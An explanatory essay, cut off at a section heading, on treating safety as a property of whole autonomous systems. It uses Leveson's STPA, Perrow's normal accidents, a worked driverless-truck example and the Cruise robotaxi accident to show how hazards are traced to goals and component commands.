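# Safety as a system-level property of autonomous systems: tracing it to goals and component behaviour before fielding

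## What it means for safety to belong to the whole system

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the world without continuous human control. Driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft and warehouse robots are examples. They all run a loop in which sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's own state, a controller (now mostly software) computes an action, and actuators such as motors and brakes carry it out. The sensors then measure what the action changed, and the loop repeats.

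Safety engineers borrowed this picture from control theory. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson lists what any controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model that estimates the process's current state and how it will respond to a command. Delays occur throughout the loop. Sensors report only at intervals, commands take time to arrive, and heavy machines take time to respond, so a controller can act correctly for a situation that has already passed.

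A component is any part of the system with its own function and tests, such as the perception program, the planner, the brakes or a human operator in a control room. A loss is an outcome that the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a failed mission. Leveson reproduces a list of losses for a probe to an icy moon that includes contaminating the moon with organisms from Earth.

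A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. Two airliners flying closer together than the rules allow are in a hazardous state, and whether they collide depends on visibility, the pilots' attention and luck. Leveson deliberately limits the term to states that the system never needs to be in. If a hazard were anything that could lead to an accident, every aircraft in flight would be in a hazardous state, and the only way to avoid it would be to keep aircraft on the ground. She also advises designers to draw the system's boundary to include the conditions they have some control over.

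A safety goal states what the whole system must always do or never do, for instance that aircraft must keep their minimum separation. An emergent property is a property of the whole that no one can determine by examining each part separately, because it depends on how the parts interact and on their surroundings. Leveson illustrates this for safety with a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but is safe to fire only in the desert.

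### Safety and reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system or component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A failure occurs when it does not meet them. Both definitions depend on the specification, which can be wrong.

Leveson's main example is the crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which investigators attributed to the software shutting off the descent engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals in the leg sensors, which was normal. But the software was required to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown and then shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so testing either one against its own requirements would not have revealed the problem.

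Such cases also occur outside space. Leveson, in the slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, describes an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. Its software was sensibly designed to block the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft on the runway, whenever the aircraft was airborne. But the aircraft was hydroplaning, and that and other factors produced sensor readings that the software classed as flight. The pilots could not engage the reversers and ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In another of her cases, a Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. Nobody involved in the test knew that the software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one had a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile.

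Conversely, a part can fail without causing harm. Old railway semaphores had weights on the signal arm so that it dropped to "stop" if the cable controlling it broke. This is a reliability failure, and trains have to wait, but nobody gets hurt. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of safety design patterns, explains the term as a move to a safe state in the event of failure.

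The semaphore's weights protect just by being present. If a digital link replaces the cable, the system has to detect when the link is dead, determine what that means and stop the train before it arrives. Leveson calls such protections active controls. They are more flexible than weights but can fail in many more ways, and autonomous machines depend on them heavily.

The two properties can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure.

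### From preventing failures to controlling behaviour

Leveson's argument starts from the way engineers usually analyse a machine, which is to study each part separately and combine the results. This method assumes that the parts behave the same alone as they do together, that they do not feed back on one another in complicated ways, and that the rules for combining them are simple. Much of structural mechanics meets these conditions. A gas does not, but its molecules are so numerous and so alike that engineers can use averages instead. Machines that rely heavily on software have too many interactions for a complete analysis and too much structure for averages to be useful.

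In machines like that, some accidents will come from interactions among parts that all meet their requirements. Leveson calls these component interaction accidents. She does not deny that broken parts also cause accidents, but she argues that better parts will not prevent accidents in which no part was faulty.

Safety therefore cannot be judged one part at a time. An engineer can estimate a valve's reliability on a bench, though only roughly, since heat or magnetic interference may change it. But it makes no sense to ask whether the valve is safe without specifying the plant it will go into.

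No single part of a system possesses safety, so engineers control it by limiting what the parts do and how they interact. In Leveson's example of a chemical reactor, the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open. This rule relates two valves, so a test of either valve alone cannot check it. For the Mars lander, the rule was that the engines must stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface. Safety becomes a problem of control, in which losses occur because nothing adequately enforced such a rule. A part may have broken, or a controller may have had a false model of the process. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, left the mooring at Zeebrugge believing that the doors to the car deck were shut, and the ferry capsized. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis that Leveson built on this argument, starts from losses and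 works down to the commands that could cause them.

The claim that "no component failed" on the Mars lander depends partly on whether a bad requirement counts as a fault. Gleirscher and Kugele raise the same question about a mobile robot, which can kill someone with every component working if it lacks the means to stop early enough for moving obstacles. They note that one may or may not count the missing feature as a fault. Calling the bad requirement a fault does not solve the practical problem, because tests against a requirement do not reveal that the requirement is wrong.

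Component quality still matters when safety is treated as a property of the whole system. *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay by DNV, a society that classifies ships and certifies technical systems, accepts that analysing component failures can be adequate for simple systems. It argues that reliable parts and redundancy can matter a good deal in complex systems but are not sufficient to make them safe.

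### A truck with nothing to spare

A worked example shows this more clearly than accidents do. A hypothetical driverless truck must carry supplies over 12 km in 15 minutes. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the trip takes 800 seconds, leaving 100 to spare. The truck's perception program detects a person 30 m away. The truck starts braking 0.5 s after detection and then slows at 5 m/s².

The distance it needs to stop has two parts. During the delay *t* the truck carries on at its speed *v* and covers *vt*. Then it slows at a constant rate *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, and so covers *v*²/2*a*. Together:

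*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = (15 × 0.5) + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m

The truck comes to rest 3.5 seconds after the person comes into view, having used exactly the 30 m it had.

Every team can report success. The brakes deliver their 5 m/s², the perception program finds people at 30 m, and the planner gets the supplies there on time. But the safety of a person on the road depends on the margin between stopping distance and sight distance. That margin is zero, and the teams' tests might not measure it.

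On a wet road, the same working brakes manage only 4 m/s². The stopping distance grows to about 35.6 m, and the truck reaches the person still moving at 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. If the road is dry but a busy processor increases the delay from 0.5 to 0.7 s, the truck needs 33 m to stop and reaches the person at about 5.5 m/s. Leveson says that when a driver brakes too late, we would not call the car's brakes unreliable, because nobody designed them for that, and the same is true of the truck's brakes.

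### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a related conclusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article on the theory he had set out in a 1984 book, Perrow counts four failures in that accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them separately, but all four interacted. The instruments gave correct but misleading indications, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and over half the core melted.

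Perrow attributed some accidents to two features of the system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack that a disturbance in one place spreads before anyone can interrupt it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system small failures will occasionally combine to defeat the safeguards however hard everyone tries. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, although they are rare. He concluded that some systems are so dangerous that society should abandon them,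 scale them back sharply or redesign them completely.

He shifted attention from the quality of parts and operators to how the system is structured. The truck is tightly coupled in his sense. It can see 30 m ahead and needs 30 m to stop, which leaves no margin, so a lapse in any one part directly endangers the person on the road.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), credit Perrow with identifying these features but think he is too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and he is right that it adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard outright, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks, and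 many of these measures make the system simpler. Designers don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to protect against it, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having listed all the ways it might sink. Dulac, Marais and Leveson also note that Perrow concentrated on combinations of failures, although interactions between parts that have not failed can be just as harmful.

These criticisms seem largely right, though the two sides disagree less than it seems. Perrow's own article reports that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so. Air traffic control, for example, did so through separation rules and narrow routes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether redesign can go far enough in the most dangerous systems, which has to be settled case by case.

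### Does "emergent" explain anything?

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, and most of the literature follows her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, an emergent property depends on the parts of a system but has some autonomy from them. A tornado, for example, depends on the matter that makes it up, yet one can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Weak emergence is compatible with the view that basic physics fixes everything, while strong emergence typically credits the whole with fundamentally new causal powers. Calling a truck's safety emergent does not require the strong version, and the encyclopedia leaves human artefacts out of its discussion.

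Computer scientist John Rushby's slides *On Emergent Misbehavior* distinguish strong from weak emergence. Emergence is strong when the behaviour of the whole in turn affects the parts, as when a flock flows round an obstacle and each bird responds to its neighbours. It is then not obvious that anyone could compute the behaviour of the whole from the parts. Emergence is weak when one can compute that behaviour, but only by simulating the system, because no accurate description is simpler than the system itself.

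Rushby suspects that "emergence", applied to engineering failures, is "more glitter than substance". Weak emergence seems to him to be a name for whatever present theories do not explain. Traffic jams, for example, seem emergent until the model of a single car includes the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake a slower one and has to brake. Jams then follow from the rules for cars, which makes them what he calls resultant, a straightforward consequence of the parts. Chemistry likewise seemed emergent until quantum mechanics explained it.

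He does not doubt the accidents. He expects them to be widespread, and he traces them to ignorance, which can take two forms even when engineers have verified everything they thought of. They may have proved that a design has properties P, Q and R and never have thought of S, which turns out to matter. Or they may have missed an interaction. Write A∥B for two components running together and ⊢ for "provably delivers". Then it is possible that

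A∥B ⊢ P and A∥C ⊢ Q, but A∥B∥C ⊬ P

Suppose a truck's planner and brakes together guarantee that it stops for any person the planner has registered, and its planner and camera together guarantee that the planner registers everyone in the picture. When the truck brakes hard for someone, its nose dips and the camera points at the road. The person drops out of the picture, so the planner releases the brakes. Every component has met its specification, but the truck has not stopped for the person. Rushby gives this kind of failure as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

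An engineer who holds that safety is irreducibly a property of the whole will spend the budget on system-level rules, on tests of the assembled machine in its real surroundings, and on whoever has authority over all the parts. She will always treat evidence about components as preliminary. An engineer who agrees with Rushby will try to reduce what the team does not yet know. She will search systematically for missing requirements, block unintended interactions by keeping components from interfering with each other's memory and computing time, and monitor the rest so that a surprise leads to a shutdown. If that work goes well, the team may be able to combine evidence about the parts into evidence about the whole "reasonably safely", as Rushby puts it.

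The truck example partly supports both Leveson and Rushby. The truck's stopping distance is resultant, since one line of algebra derives it from the component figures. But someone had to think of writing that line, and nothing in the brake specification prompts it. Leveson herself says that an apple's shape can eventually be explained in terms of its cells, although "shape" means nothing at the level of a cell. Her case for controlling interactions needs no more than this, so it survives Rushby's doubt. His doubt does rule out treating "safety is emergent" as an explanation. The phrase is better read as a reminder that the model may be missing something.

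### Benchmark scores as component tests

In July 2026, Kroll, Smart and colleagues extended the argument to artificial intelligence in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and AUC (area under the curve) is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another. Kroll and colleagues argue that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or cases) for fairness, bias, alignment or even "safety" are properties of a component. The system also includes the data pipeline, the interface, the people who act on the model's output and the incentives they work under. In their view, good scores are necessary but do not on their own establish that the system is safe.

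A clear example is a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used each patient's past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients spend far less than others on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Measuring how accurately the model predicted costs could not have revealed this problem.

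Kroll and colleagues argue that this also applies to a large general-purpose model, because treating it as a single component with nothing to interact with only groups a vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions under one name. Adding a filter to catch bad outputs does not help by itself, since the filter is another component.

The logical part of this argument is hard to fault, but the historical part is weaker. Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a disaster that arose from interactions, with no single component failure behind it, while Perrow did not count it as a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. We also cannot learn from past disasters how much a better score lowers risk, because that depends on the use. Suppose the truck's perception program has an almost perfect score for recognising people in photographs,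 and finds them at 30 m on the road. At 15 m/s, the truck has just enough distance to stop. At 16 m/s it needs 33.6 m, so the same program, with the same score, is no longer good enough.

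## Stating mission goals, losses and hazards together

How far the truck's perception program must see depends on how fast the truck must go, which depends on the mission. A developer's first task is therefore to write down what the system is for, which losses are unacceptable, which hazards lead to them, and where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

Mission goals, losses and hazards belong together because each limits the others. A team that writes down only delivery goals will learn late how those goals reduce safety. Safety rules alone are not enough either, because a team can satisfy them all by leaving the truck in the depot. Leveson's book chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* illustrates this with TCAS, which warns airline pilots of an impending mid-air collision. TCAS must not interfere with air traffic control on the ground, but that cannot be its purpose,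 since the surest way to avoid interference is not to build TCAS. Leveson calls this requirement a constraint, meaning a limit on how the system may achieve its purpose, and advises engineers to record goals and constraints separately so that they can see what each design gives up.

Early choices are also hard to reverse. NASA decided at the outset not to give the Space Shuttle a crew escape system. The idea came back after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, but by then there was no cost-effective way to add one.

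### Losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook*'s chapter on the basic method suggests asking each group of stakeholders what they value and turning each answer into a loss. Its examples include death, injury, a failed mission, leaked information and dissatisfied customers. A loss should not mention a component or a cause, such as "brake failure", because that would narrow the search before it begins.

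For the supply truck, three losses will do: someone dies or is injured (L1), the truck is wrecked (L2), or the supplies arrive late or not at all (L3). Each hazard then names the system, the condition to prevent and the losses it can lead to:

- H1: The truck is moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see (L1, L2).
- H2: The truck is off the road (L1, L2, L3).
- H3: The truck has too little time left for the distance still to go (L3).

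H1 leads to a death only if someone is standing just out of sight. The designers cannot control where people stand, but they can control the truck's speed. Inverting the hazard gives the safety goal that the truck must always be able to stop within the visible distance. Thomas adds a second kind of goal for when prevention has failed: if the truck is going too fast for the visibility, it must slow down at once.

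He advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. He says that listing more than seven to ten hazards usually means the team has gone into detail too soon. He also advises against naming a solution in a safety goal, because "the truck must have a thermal camera" rules out better solutions that the team has not yet considered.

Leveson says that the hazards to consider are the ones everyone involved agrees on, and that no list is right or wrong. The list therefore depends heavily on who takes part. The people who will walk along the truck's road are unlikely to be at the meeting, so a regulator or someone else has to speak for them.

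### Where the system ends

Analysts choose the system boundary. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, describes it in its STPA notes as an arbitrary construct that need not match any physical boundary. In Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers control only the release, so the release is the hazard.

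The narrowest boundary for the truck is the vehicle alone. A remote operator who takes 40 seconds to answer a call is then part of the surroundings, and the truck has to cope with the delay. If the boundary also includes the remote staff, their number, their screens and the radio link become part of the design. A boundary around the whole fleet adds hazards that no single truck has. If the radio link fails and every truck stops where it is, each may be standing safely while together they block the road to a hospital. Bystanders usually stay outside the boundary because designers cannot give them orders, though whoever runs a military base can close a road to them.

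A wider boundary requires more analysis and agreement among more organisations, while a narrower one requires more assumptions about what lies outside, which the team has to write down. The designers of TCAS assumed that the other aircraft would not defeat the escape manoeuvre by manoeuvring abruptly, which puts an obligation on pilots and controllers. They also required TCAS to work for aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that airliners fly at no more than 600. If airliners become faster, an engineer who can find that assumption knows which number to change. Leveson writes that without the record, such numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

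### What the machine has to decide

An order to deliver supplies need not tell a human truck driver to slow down in fog. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military testers, warns that descriptions of how a system will operate traditionally leave out many assumptions because people can infer them. Removing the driver also shifts much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

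The guidebook therefore asks developers to derive four things from the mission, early in a programme.

The developers have to list the decisions that the machine must make. The truck must choose its speed, decide when to brake, choose between waiting behind an obstacle and driving round it, and recognise when to ask for help. The developers may not want the truck to decide whether the cargo is urgent enough to justify extra risk. The guidebook recommends stating explicitly which decisions the machine should make.

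The next step is to list the information each decision needs. To choose a speed, the truck needs estimates of its current detection range, the road's grip, its own processing time and the time it has left. Writing this list reveals a gap, because a program can detect people at 30 m in clear air without estimating how far away it would detect them in the present weather.

The developers also need a criterion for judging a decision. A speed is acceptable if the truck's stopping distance is no longer than its sight distance, and the best speed is the highest acceptable one. The criterion applies to the choice of speed rather than the result, so driving too fast through fog is a bad decision even if the truck meets nobody.

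Finally, they have to set the operating conditions: the places, weather, traffic and tasks they intend the system for. If they do not specify whether these include fog, a tester who sees the truck fail in fog cannot tell whether it has failed a requirement.

### How requirements go wrong

The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects in its workspace while picking up a tool. Engineers might write "the arm shall not contact objects". That rule is too broad and contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", since a tool is an object. They might then restrict the rule to a list of objects to avoid, which is too narrow because no list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Or they might remove the detailed rules as untestable and keep only the top-level aim, which leaves the designer with no idea what the arm needs to do.

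It is easy to make the same mistakes when specifying safety for the truck. "Drive safely" is untestable. "Brake for pedestrians and cyclists" leaves out someone lying in the road. "Never exceed 15 m/s" is easy to test but doesn't stop the truck from driving too fast in fog.

Poor requirements are an old problem. Van Lamsweerde (2003), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, quotes a 1995 survey of 350 US companies and 8,000 software projects, in which a third of the projects failed and poor requirements were blamed in about half the responses. Such figures are weak evidence because they record what people blamed. But Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of expert workshops, still called the lack of actionable, unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems.

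The Department of Defense advises developers to state what the system should do rather than how, ask for the minimum capability needed, use measurable goals, record assumptions and check the requirements for conflicts. It also concedes that nobody can know in advance all the situations an autonomous system will meet. Even well-worded requirements can therefore have gaps, and developers also need a way to search for them.

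### Asking how and why

Goal-oriented requirements engineering offers one way to state goals, losses and hazards together. In *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00* (2000), Axel van Lamsweerde, a computer scientist at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, describes the field's task as identifying the goals of a planned system, turning them into services and constraints, and assigning responsibility for these to agents, which may be people, devices or software. KAOS, the method he helped to develop, does this with a diagram of goals.

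An analyst asks how the system will achieve a goal. The answers are subgoals that together are enough to achieve it. The analyst then asks the same question of each subgoal, until a single agent can take responsibility for each one that remains. A subgoal assigned to the new software is a requirement, and one assigned to people or things outside the software is an expectation, which somebody has to check.

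Asking why a requirement exists can reveal the higher-level goal behind it. Suppose the truck's developers start from the rule "average at least 13.3 m/s" because the truck has 12 km to cover in 15 minutes. Perhaps it has only 15 minutes because the outpost needs the supplies by noon and the depot usually finishes loading at 11:45. Then the real goal is arrival by noon, and faster loading would serve it as well as faster driving.

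The method also makes analysts look for trouble. An obstacle to a goal *G* is a condition *O* that could really occur and that, given the known facts *F* about the world, rules the goal out:

*O* and *F* together imply not-*G*

The analyst looks for obstacles to each goal, such as a fallen tree when the goal is to arrive on time. The analyst then deals with them by changing the design, weakening the goal or adding a new goal.

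Conflicts involve two or more goals. Few teams write down goals that flatly contradict each other, and when they do, someone usually notices. It is more common for two goals to be compatible until some condition *B* arises:

*G*₁, *G*₂ and *F* are consistent, but *G*₁, *G*₂, *F* and *B* are not

A test in which *B* never occurs will not reveal the conflict, however often the team repeats it.

### The truck in fog

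On a clear day, the truck can stop within the distance it sees and also arrive within 15 minutes. Then fog cuts its sight to 20 m. With the same delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², its highest acceptable speed *v* satisfies

0.5*v* + *v*²/10 = 20, so *v* ≈ 11.9 m/s

At that speed, 12 km takes 1,012 seconds, or almost 17 minutes, so the truck misses its deadline by nearly two minutes. To meet the deadline, it has to average 12,000/900 ≈ 13.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs 6.7 + 17.8 ≈ 24.4 m to stop. If a person then appears 20 m ahead, the truck is still moving at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) when it reaches them.

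In clear weather, the truck has 100 seconds to spare. Each kilometre of fog adds about 18 seconds to its trip, so it can cross about 5.6 km of fog and still arrive on time. The conflict arises only beyond that distance, when the truck cannot both slow down for the fog and arrive on time.

| Resolution | What it takes | Who can agree to it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive late | About 112 s beyond the deadline | Whoever needs the supplies |
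| Leave earlier | Loading finished two minutes sooner | The depot |
| Shorten the trip | A handover point 1.3 km nearer | The outpost |
| See further | Detection at 24.4 m in fog | The developer and whoever pays |
| Brake harder | 6.7 m/s² instead of 5 | The developer |
| React faster | A delay of 0.17 s instead of 0.5 s | The developer |
| Keep people off the road | A closed road along the foggy stretch | Whoever controls the road |
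| Stay in the depot | No delivery in thick fog | Whoever needs the supplies |

The purely technical options look weakest. Cutting the delay to a third would probably mean redesigning the computer and the brakes. Harder braking depends on grip, and fog often leaves the road wet. The brakes manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road, which limits the truck to 10.8 m/s in this fog, so it needs about 18.5 minutes. A better sensor could solve the problem, but only down to some minimum visibility. Leaving earlier causes little disruption if someone forecasts the fog. Closing the road keeps people out of danger without slowing the truck, but only as long as they respect the closure.

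The table also shows why the choice should not be left to whoever programs the planner. A programmer can settle the conflict with one number, the weight that the planner gives to lateness against closeness to people, without anyone else learning that there was a choice. Leveson recommends that the stakeholders rank the losses in advance, so that the hazards and design features inherit the ranking. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) builds a similar distinction into the machine by dividing its goals into critical properties, which it must never violate, and best-effort properties, which it trades off against one another. If stopping within the distance it can see is critical and punctuality is best-effort, the truck slows down and arrives late.

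Somebody still has to decide which goals are critical. The commander who set the deadline can relax it, but should not be able to relax the stopping rule alone, because the risk falls on other people and those who decide on fielding should judge how much of it is acceptable. Even a firm ranking of lives above deadlines can fail to resolve a conflict. If the cargo is blood for a wounded soldier, someone may also die if it arrives late. The developers need to find such conflicts before the system first operates in fog.

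### The Cruise accident

A driverless taxi in San Francisco encountered a conflict of this kind on 2 October 2023. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that operated it, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. The safety engineer Philip Koopman then combined the timelines from their reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out, and Cruise published Exponent's analysis with parts blacked out. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

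At 9:29 p.m., the empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. During the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

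She left the taxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, and the Nissan hit her at 35 km/h. The taxi had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. The impact threw her into the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it. According to Exponent, braking at that moment would have prevented the taxi from hitting her. The taxi commanded braking about half a second later, hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

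The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 m. She survived with severe injuries.

Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade journal, reported that Exponent blamed three errors for the second movement. The taxi had lost track of the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and misjudged its own position. It classed the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent found no failed hardware or software, but the software never recognised the woman's legs as a trapped person, although a side camera had them in view throughout.

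Asking why the taxi pulled over leads to a sensible goal, which was to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash. A car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second collision or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way. In his shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to such criticism, though the published report gives no reason beyond the minimal risk condition.

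A second goal applied, which was to stay still whenever a person might be under the car. The two goals are compatible after almost every stop, but they conflict after a collision with someone the car can no longer locate. Distinguishing side impacts from frontal ones could have prevented the conflict only if the car classified impacts correctly, and it had to do so when its sensors were least able to. The woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser scanners.

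Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into another lane. This disagreement matters less under the method in this section, because anyone can list "the vehicle moves with a person under it" as a hazard without imagining the Nissan's role, though this is easier to say after the accident. Neither investigation covered safety engineering practice, so they do not establish whether anyone at Cruise had considered that hazard.

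The choice of system boundary matters here too. Pulling over at once may look like the best the car alone could do, but the wider system included Cruise's remote staff in Arizona, who could advise a car when it asked for help but could not steer it. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The investigation never established exactly what they saw, according to Fortune (2024). Koopman thinks they seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team learned of it only early the next morning. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

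These failures had large consequences for Cruise. The company met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and did not mention the dragging. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

Koopman proposes weakening the goal of clearing the lane. After a collision that may have involved a person, the car should stay where it is until it has located everyone, including anyone underneath it, or until remote staff tell it to move. This would sometimes block a lane for a while, but Koopman considers the delay justified whatever the public pressure. An absolute ban on moving would also be a problem, since a car can come to rest on a railway crossing.

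## Tracing hazards to component behaviour through the control structure

Listing "the vehicle moves with a person under it" as a hazard does not tell a team which components could cause it. When this happened with a Cruise taxi, the software that classified the impact, the rule for pulling over and the remote staff all played a part. Analysts using STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, trace hazards to components through commands. They ask which commands could put the system into the hazardous state, who or what gives them, and why they might be given at the wrong moment.

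Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the analysis into four steps: defining its purpose, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions and identifying loss scenarios. Each step uses the results of the previous one, although teams correct earlier steps as they learn more.

To define the purpose, analysts start from what the stakeholders value and where the system ends, and produce numbered losses, hazards and safety goals. The supply truck already has these, including L1 (a death or injury) and H1 (moving too fast to stop within the distance it can see). For a larger system, analysts can split a hazard by asking what someone has to control to prevent it. An aircraft comes too close to objects on the ground if it slows down, speeds up or steers wrongly, and Leveson and Thomas derive ten narrower hazards from those three activities, including braking during take-off once it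 is too late to stop.

### Drawing who controls what

The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, through which commands and feedback. Analysts draw it from the safety goals and whatever they know of the design. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page, so commands run down and feedback runs up. In the truck's diagram, a remote operator at the top can order the truck to stop or let it continue. The planner below the operator can command steering, acceleration and braking, and the truck is at the bottom. The camera and wheel sensors send feedback to the planner, which sends feedback to the operator.

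In STPA, a controller's process model is its model of the thing it controls, and its control algorithm is the set of rules it uses to choose commands. In a person, these are usually called a mental model and procedures, and analysts can examine them in the same way.

Leveson and Thomas fill in the diagram by reasoning from the goals. They give each controller responsibilities, then list the commands it needs to fulfil them, the information it needs to choose among those commands, and the feedback that could supply that information. For instance, an airliner's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs to detect skidding, which it can do from the wheel speeds. In the truck's diagram, the planner needs an estimate of current sight distance to choose a speed, but no arrow carries that estimate to it.

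Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal such a flaw. The diagram may also show that two controllers can send contradictory commands to the same component, with no way to resolve the conflict.

The diagram leaves out the physical layout. An order from the operator may pass through a console, a radio and a satellite, but it appears as one arrow. The arrow means only that a path for the order exists. The later steps cover whether the order arrives and whether the receiver obeys it.

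Engineers can find this kind of abstraction hard. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* (McCafferty and Bumgardner, 2024) describes an analysis of a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. Their team at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre started from the block diagram of the aircraft's electronics, and its first control structure looked almost the same as that diagram. The team mistook a box labelled "Datalink Management Unit" for a controller until the design engineers explained that it was a network switch. By the time the control structure was right, several members had found that their assumptions about how the aircraft worked were wrong. McCafferty and Bumgardner count the resulting shared understanding among the main benefits of the exercise.

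### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

Analysts then look for circumstances in which each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard. The controller can fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it is unsafe, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies these four categories to the planner's command to brake.

| Category | Unsafe control action | Component goal |
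|---|---|---|
| Not given | U1: The planner does not command braking when the truck is doing 15 m/s and fog has cut its sight to 20 m (H1) | Command braking whenever the stopping distance exceeds the sight distance |
| Given | U2: The planner commands full braking on a wet bend, and the truck slides off the road (H2) | Do not command more braking than the tyres can hold in the bend |
| Mistimed | U3: The planner commands braking so late that it starts 0.7 s after the camera detects a person 30 m away (H1) | Command braking early enough for it to start within 0.5 s of detection |
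| Wrong duration | U4: The planner releases the brakes while a person is still on the road ahead (H1) | Keep braking until the truck has stopped or the person has left the road |

The right-hand column holds the useful output of this step. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence pattern for each category, so an analyst can turn an unsafe control action into a requirement almost mechanically. "Does not provide the command when D" becomes "shall provide the command when D", and a mistimed command becomes a limit of a given number of seconds after a given event.

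Each entry needs to include the circumstances, because they determine whether braking is safe. Braking can save a pedestrian on a straight road but put the truck in a ditch on a wet bend. The entry's category matters less. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that some cases fit more than one category; for example, lowering the landing gear too late may be no better than not lowering it. They advise recording the case and worrying about its category only if that would change the remedy.

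These four categories leave little out, because any command is either present or absent and has a time and a duration. The possible circumstances are not limited in this way, so an analyst who has never thought about fog will not find U1, however carefully she goes through the table.

### Why a controller would do that

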